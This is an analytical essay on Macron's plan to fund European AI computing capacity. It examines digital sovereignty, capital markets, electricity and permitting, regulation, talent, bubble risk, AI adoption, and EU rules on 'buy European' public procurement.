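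The government also points to French projects, such as the venture between Orange and Morrison, which it presents as a strategic investment in European digital sovereignty. Orange would bring its own sites and customers, which gives it a stronger claim to support that goal than a foreign landlord has. But Morrison is a New Zealand investment manager, and the venture's 400 megawatts is less than 3 per cent of the capacity that developers have reserved.

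In 2025, Macron wanted to work with American and Asian investors while urging European companies to buy European. He said Americans, Chinese and Indians bought domestic products when good ones were available. This could work if foreign money paid for buildings and European companies filled them, but his speech contained no rule to ensure this.

His November 2026 proposal to reserve part of the computing capacity for Europeans comes closer to answering the critics. It would matter most if it applied to foreign projects that already hold grid reservations, because they have most of the power. The government could make European access a condition for a fast connection, but it would have the most leverage before RTE signs a contract, and RTE signed the one for the first stage at Fouju in January.

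## Is money what Europe lacks?

Europe has enough money to pay for Macron's plan many times over, but too little of it reaches European AI companies, either as investment or as orders. The EU spends €264 billion a year on American proprietary IT products and services, according to a Commission strategy that the law firm Covington quotes on its blog Inside Global Tech (2026). The €50 billion Macron wants for computing over five years equals about ten weeks of that spending.

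### The case for spending more

Fortune (2026) reported from VivaTech that the risk of dependence felt much more real to European companies and policymakers after the American order in June that withdrew Anthropic's newest models. The telecoms company Orange said that Europe needed an AI service it could control and that nobody would switch off "on a whim", according to a Reuters report on the website of the stock exchange operator Euronext. Orange sells cloud services and would profit from such demand, but a hospital or bank that organises its work around one foreign model has good reason to share the worry.

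Building an alternative to American AI requires scale. A Commission report from June described European AI providers as "struggling to work at the frontier" and predicted that companies and public authorities would keep relying on American ones, ABC News reported. More computing power would help the European providers but may not be enough. ABC News also judged that Mistral had not kept pace with China's DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek has had to work around American limits on chip exports.

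The best argument for public money is that investors cannot charge for security of supply. A European data centre protects even companies that use American services, because they would have somewhere to go if Washington cut them off. Those companies pay nothing for this protection until they need it, so the data centre's owner has no reason to provide enough of it. Governments require emergency oil stocks for much the same reason. But the protection works only if the operator can make room in an emergency. An operator that had sold all its capacity for the next five years would be little help.

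A rough calculation shows what such insurance might be worth. Suppose that losing American AI for a year would cost the EU 1 per cent of its output, or €185 billion, and that European capacity would prevent half of that loss. Spending €10 billion a year would then be worthwhile if the chance of a cut-off was at least 11 per cent a year. That is high for such a hostile act, and the June order lasted only 18 days. But data centres also earn money, and if customers covered 80 per cent of the cost, a chance of about 2 per cent would be enough. The case for public spending therefore depends heavily on finding customers.

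### Savings that stay out of AI

Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the Paris start-up PRISM Eval, thinks money is the problem. Quoted during the AI Action Summit, he said Europeans are good at research and not bad at innovating but lack "capitalistic firepower" (Walt, 2025, *At the Paris AI summit, the tech world asks*).

Europe has more savings than that remark suggests. EU households saved €1.39 trillion in 2022, compared with €840 billion in the United States, according to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. Macron's €10 billion a year would be less than 1 per cent of the EU total. But many Europeans keep their savings in bank deposits, and banks are poorly suited to financing young companies that may fail. In the United States, pension funds and other large investors take more of that risk. France and Germany pay most pensions directly out of current workers' contributions,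 so they have fewer pension funds.

National borders make it worse, because an investor who buys shares in companies in five EU countries has to deal with five sets of company, tax and insolvency law. Science|Business reported that in November 2025 Macron called for a Capital Markets Union, to make investing across these borders easier, and for a "28th regime", an optional set of company rules valid throughout the EU. The Commission proposed the company rules in March 2026 under the name "EU Inc.", according to an overview of EU legislation by the Austrian Ministry of Justice. They would save a growing company some legal work, but tax and employment law would remain largely national.

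The Commission's proposed Innovation Act deals with a narrower problem. A young company's most valuable asset may be a patent, but banks hesitate to accept patents as security for loans because they are hard to value. The act would create a common EU method for valuing such assets. The Commission expects this to unlock €10.2 billion a year in loans and venture capital, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic Public Procurement rules* (2026). That forecast is slightly higher than Macron's annual sum, but it covers every industry.

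These reforms could eventually do more than a new fund, because they would affect private savings every year. But they are slow, and the EU still has not finished the Capital Markets Union it began in 2015. Public money can fill some of the gap, as long as governments do not treat it as a reason to put off the reforms. France has limited room for this because its public debt is at a record high, as Walt noted.

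### Expensive electricity

Electricity costs two to three times as much in Europe as in the United States and China, but this raises the cost of AI computing by a much smaller proportion, because chips cost far more than power. European prices would add 7 to 14 per cent to what an American hyperscaler pays to run a gigawatt of computing for a year. That difference would still matter to customers who compare prices closely, and the same electricity prices hurt factories and chemical plants much more.

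Permit delays are harder to solve with money. Under the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed on 3 June, every member state would have to designate at least one zone where data centres receive permits within 12 months. Certain strategic projects could also get easier access to EU funds, Inside Global Tech reports. The Commission aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*. That requires growth of 17 to 25 per cent a year. The zones could help, but developers with permits still have to wait for a grid connection. Parliament and the member states have also yet to agree on the act.

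### Does regulation hold Europe back?

US vice-president JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that Europe's AI rules could "kill a transformative industry just as it is taking off". Investors and executives put it more mildly to Walt, saying that European privacy, environmental and AI rules could limit companies, or at least make founders believe their growth had limits.

The history of cloud computing suggests that AI regulation is not the main cause of Europe's lag in AI. According to the Commission, European providers' share of their home cloud market fell from about 29 per cent in 2017 to around 15 per cent in 2022, before the AI Act came into force in 2024. American companies must also follow EU rules when they sell in Europe, so the rules do not formally favour them.

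Regulation may in practice give large established companies an advantage. Philippe Aghion, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics for his work on innovation and growth, warned that these companies know how to handle regulation and newcomers do not. A company with hundreds of lawyers can absorb a new reporting duty that would occupy a start-up's whole management for weeks. This is a good reason to simplify the rules or exempt small companies from some of them, but a weaker reason to drop safety rules for the most powerful models, which few companies can afford to build anyway. Macron takes a similar position, since he wants simpler rules but argues that people need to trust AI before they will use it.

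Some of the most damaging barriers have little to do with AI. Macron described them in November 2025 as "tariffs we inflicted on our own economies". A French software company that wants customers in Germany, Poland and Spain needs advice on three more legal systems, while an American one can reach a larger market in its own country.

### Founders and researchers

Many French researchers have built their careers in the United States. The mathematician Emmanuel Candès graduated from the École Polytechnique, took his doctorate at Stanford in 1998 and stayed. He told Walt that America gives young people a lot of freedom and resources. He was struck by how many American companies begin with graduate students who pursue their own ideas and then find investors. He thinks European universities take fewer risks.

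About 40 French and American entrepreneurs and financial executives who met for breakfast during the 2025 summit thought European founders lacked the all-consuming ambition of Silicon Valley. In France, top graduates have traditionally preferred to rise through large corporations. Thomas Wolf, co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, which has its main headquarters in New York, also said a lack of ambition was a limit and urged founders to think of their companies as global.

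Ambition is hard to measure, and it may partly depend on how much funding is available. A graduate is more likely to start a company if several friends have already found investors for theirs. Resources, one of the two things Candès praises, also cost money.

France does not always lose its AI talent permanently. American companies helped train Mistral's three founders, who had worked for Google DeepMind and Meta. Yann LeCun, whom Walt cited as an example of French talent that left, has since quit Meta and started a company headquartered in Paris. These are individual cases, but they suggest that researchers will work in Europe when they can get the computing power and salaries they want there.

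### Investing at the top of a boom

Europe may also be about to spend heavily at a bad time. In November 2026 the Bank of England called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", Reuters reported. It warned that this could let problems in one part of the system spread more easily. It also said that share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures despite recent falls. Those prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

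Financing is circular when a supplier invests in a customer who then buys its products. Sales look strong as long as the investment continues, but if the customer's value falls, the supplier loses on both its investment and its sales. Europe's projects have some of these links too. Nvidia is a shareholder in Campus IA and the likely supplier of its chips, and ASML is both a shareholder in Mistral and a buyer of its computing time.

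The usual answer is that public computing capacity remains useful after a crash. Scientists would still need to run climate models, and hospitals would still want AI that works under European law. After the dot-com crash of 2000, telecoms companies went bankrupt, but their fibre-optic cables stayed in the ground and others used them cheaply for decades.

This answer is good for buildings and power lines but weak for computing equipment, which makes up about three-quarters of the cost and loses value quickly whether or not there is a crash. A government that waited for a crash could also buy chips for less.

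Waiting is also risky, because nobody knows when a crash will come, and customers who sign long contracts with American providers are hard to win back. A sensible compromise would be to prepare sites and grid connections now and order the chips in stages as customers commit. Europe would then lose less if demand collapsed, though it might miss Macron's 2028 deadline.

### Building models or using them

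Most countries benefited from computers without making them, so Europe might likewise do better to help its companies use AI than to compete with American developers. Von der Leyen moved towards this view in September, and Macron shares part of it. In November 2025 he said the United States and China were ahead in innovation and large language models, and that Europe needed to improve in AI services and applications. He argued that faster adoption would help European champions and was the best way to raise productivity in the rest of the economy.

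France wants all large companies, 80 per cent of small and medium-sized ones and half of very small ones to use AI by 2030, Science|Business reported. Such targets are easy to meet on paper, since a company could claim to use AI if a manager had once used a chatbot to write a letter. Subsidies have a similar weakness. According to Euronews' *Les ambitions de l'UE en matière de GenAI* (2026), the EU wants to encourage adoption without paying for "AI-washing", projects that promise innovation and deliver little, as some earlier programmes did.

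Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for AI at the time, said that Europeans readily use AI privately, and often at work without telling their employer, but that companies have more difficulty adopting it. Companies need training, talks with employees, commitment from the chief executive and help for people whose jobs will change, none of which more computing capacity would provide.

For productivity alone, adoption probably deserves more attention than frontier models. A German factory gains just as much from an American model as from a French one of the same quality. But an American developer can withdraw a hosted model overnight, whereas a computer kept working after its buyer had paid for it. The more Europe relies on such models, the more a withdrawal would hurt. Aghion also sees a risk that American giants will dominate AI as they already dominate cloud services.

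### Macron's answer on demand

In June, Macron called on Europeans to prefer European technology and support open source, warning that they would otherwise be consumers of technology made by others, Lellouche reported. He spoke at an Élysée reception for VivaTech's tenth anniversary on 19 June, according to a photo caption in BTA's *France Politics* (2026). That was a week after the American order. His speech also covered the introduction of an AI assistant in the French civil service, where the state is the customer. Open source fits his argument because users can keep a model they have downloaded.

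Macron had already made this case in Berlin in November 2025, when he warned that Europe must not become a "vassal" of American and Chinese technology companies (Daily Sabah, 2025). A week later he said that China gave exclusivity to its own products and the United States preferred its own, while the EU in practice had a "non-European preference". He also asked large companies to adopt European products where competitive ones existed. In Antwerp in February 2026, he extended his appeal to chips and chemicals, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron on Collision Course With Germany Over ‘Buy European’* (2026).

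Customer demand could support much more computing in Europe. An operator would need about €7.8 billion a year from customers to cover the cost of a gigawatt of computing capacity, which is 3 per cent of the €264 billion the EU spends each year on American IT. Shifting even that share to European suppliers would be difficult, because much of the money pays for products with no good European equivalent.

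### What public buyers may do now

Public purchasing accounts for around 15 per cent of the EU's GDP. Public buyers must treat bidders from all EU countries equally. For contracts covered by the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, the same applies to bidders from countries that have signed it, which include the United States but not China. In the Kolin and Qingdao cases, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that companies from countries without such an agreement cannot demand equal treatment.

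A city can therefore turn away a Chinese supplier, but usually cannot reject an American one for being American. It can still set security conditions that American companies find hard to meet, as France does with its SecNumCloud certificate for sensitive data.

### What the Commission has proposed

The Public Procurement Act, which the Commission proposed on 9 September, would turn these court rulings into specific options for public buyers. They could restrict a tender to certain bidders, require a minimum share of European content or give European offers an advantage on price or points, according to Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation*. But bidders and products covered by the EU's trade commitments, including many American ones, would benefit alongside European ones.

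So the general preference would mainly affect China, while Europe depends mainly on American providers for cloud computing and AI models. Euractiv's *Marchés publics* drew the same conclusion about China from a draft. The act would set common rules for preferences required by laws on particular industries, according to Kroet and Pandiello (2026) in *EU’s procurement overhaul sets framework for ‘European preference’*. It would not impose a blanket duty to buy European. The Commission could exclude bidders from a country that denied Europeans fair access, or where it saw a dangerous dependence on foreign supplies. It could try to use this power against American providers, but that would be a serious political step.

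The Cloud and AI Development Act goes further. Cloud providers would have to meet one of four security levels to sell to the public sector:

| Level | Main requirements | Could an American provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | Yes, if it need not report unexploited security flaws to foreign authorities |
| 2 | Operating staff also in the EU, a European certificate, audits of foreign software | Yes, with protection against foreign access to data, sanctions and trade controls |
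| 3 | European ownership and control | Only if the Commission recognises the United States as an exception |
| 4 | Also effective control over all software | No |

For level 3, the Commission can recognise a country only if its government cannot force cloud providers to disrupt their service. After the June order, the United States would have trouble meeting that condition. Member states would decide where the higher levels apply, in fields such as energy, health, transport and defence. The effect may still be small, as Euractiv reports that the plan should give EU companies a market share of 1 to 10 per cent.

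Buyers of cloud and AI services would also have to award points for a bidder's contribution to Europe's technology industry, for example through research or European components. The Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120. Suppose price counts for 60 points, and each bidder receives a share of them equal to the lowest price divided by its own. A European company that charged 20 per cent more than the cheapest bidder would lose 10 points, which it could make up with the European criterion, but at 40 per cent more it would lose 17, which is more than the criterion offers. American companies with laboratories in Europe would also earn some of the 15 points, so the European company's advantage would be smaller.

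### Cost, quality and retaliation

Karine Brunet, chief operating officer of the consultancy Capgemini, said in a Reuters report carried by Euronext that European cloud services can cost up to 40 per cent more. At that premium, moving a tenth of the EU's spending on American IT to European suppliers would cost an extra €10.6 billion a year, slightly more than Macron's plan for computing. Some of the money would return as European wages and taxes. A draft of the Innovation Act would usefully let public bodies turn to suppliers from more foreign countries if they would otherwise have to pay 20 per cent more.

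The quality of European technology is the harder problem. Isabelle Szczepanski argued on a French technology news site that Europe had plenty of strategies, plans and rhetoric, but above all lacked technological results. If she is right, a preference for European products could force civil servants to use worse tools (Szczepanski (2026), in *Fable 5*). Macron's request to companies avoids this because it applies only where a competitive European product exists. But suppliers improve by serving demanding customers, so a European company that never wins a contract may never become competitive. Modest, temporary preferences would give such companies a chance without protecting bad products permanently.

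Retaliation would be most likely if Europe openly excluded American companies. The procurement agreement also gives European companies access to American public contracts, and Washington could withdraw that access. Siemens, SAP, Ericsson and Nokia, which make up half of the Tech Creators, all have large American businesses and so have a reason to prefer a mild version of Macron's policy. Security conditions that apply to every bidder are less risky than a ban by nationality, although American officials may not see much difference.

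A preference for European suppliers could also damage the single market. Marko Turudić, a professor at the University of Zagreb, told Euractiv that some governments had begun to discriminate against suppliers from other EU countries. If France bought only from Mistral and Germany only from SAP, neither company would gain the large home market that the policy is meant to create.

Lawyers also expect complications. The cloud proposal adds to an already complex set of purchasing rules, according to Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. Inside Global Tech warns that public authorities may delay moving to the cloud until they know which security level applies to them, which would slow the adoption Macron wants to speed up. In a simpler step, France and Germany's relaunched joint forum will list European alternatives to foreign digital services, according to The Innovator's *Key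 Takeaways From VivaTech 2026* (2026). Such a list costs little and can introduce buyers to European suppliers they have never heard of.

### Reactions to the appeal

Early coverage of the summit quoted mainly its participants. The companies wanted faster permits and more money for infrastructure. Several governments signed the Paris call, but their positions in EU negotiations show that they are far from agreeing with Macron on the details.

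In September, twelve governments opposed France's wish for a strict European preference in the defence part of the planned Competitiveness Fund, according to Euractiv's *Douze pays s’opposent à la volonté française d’une préférence européenne*. They called openness to other countries a very important signal to allies. At least five of the twelve (Germany, Italy, Finland, Sweden and the Netherlands) were represented at the Tech Creators summit, which the Netherlands co-hosted. They might accept stricter rules for AI than for defence, where they depend on allies outside the EU, but the same fund would pay for much of the AI investment.

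Germany is the most important opponent. Euronews' *Germany seeks wider 'Made with Europe' rules in clash with France* (2026) reported that Germany's push for wider rules set up a clash with France. For industrial products such as aluminium and cement, the Commission would treat goods from trading partners as European if those partners did not discriminate against EU producers. Germany supports this, but France wants stricter rules.

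Even so, opinion has moved toward Macron's view. "Everyone has become more French," Zach Meyers of the Brussels think tank CERRE told Euractiv. Stéphane Séjourné, the French commissioner responsible for industry, said he wanted a Europe "not afraid to favor its companies", according to Ara's *European preference*.

Macron's critics in France, on both the left and the right, often agree with him about dependence but object to who benefits from the investment. Cyrielle Chatelain, who leads the Greens in the National Assembly, signed the report of the Assembly's inquiry before the summit, and Christophe Gomart, a conservative, repeated the complaint three days after the summit. Critics like these could support more public money for European computing if it came with firm rules on who may own and use the data centres.
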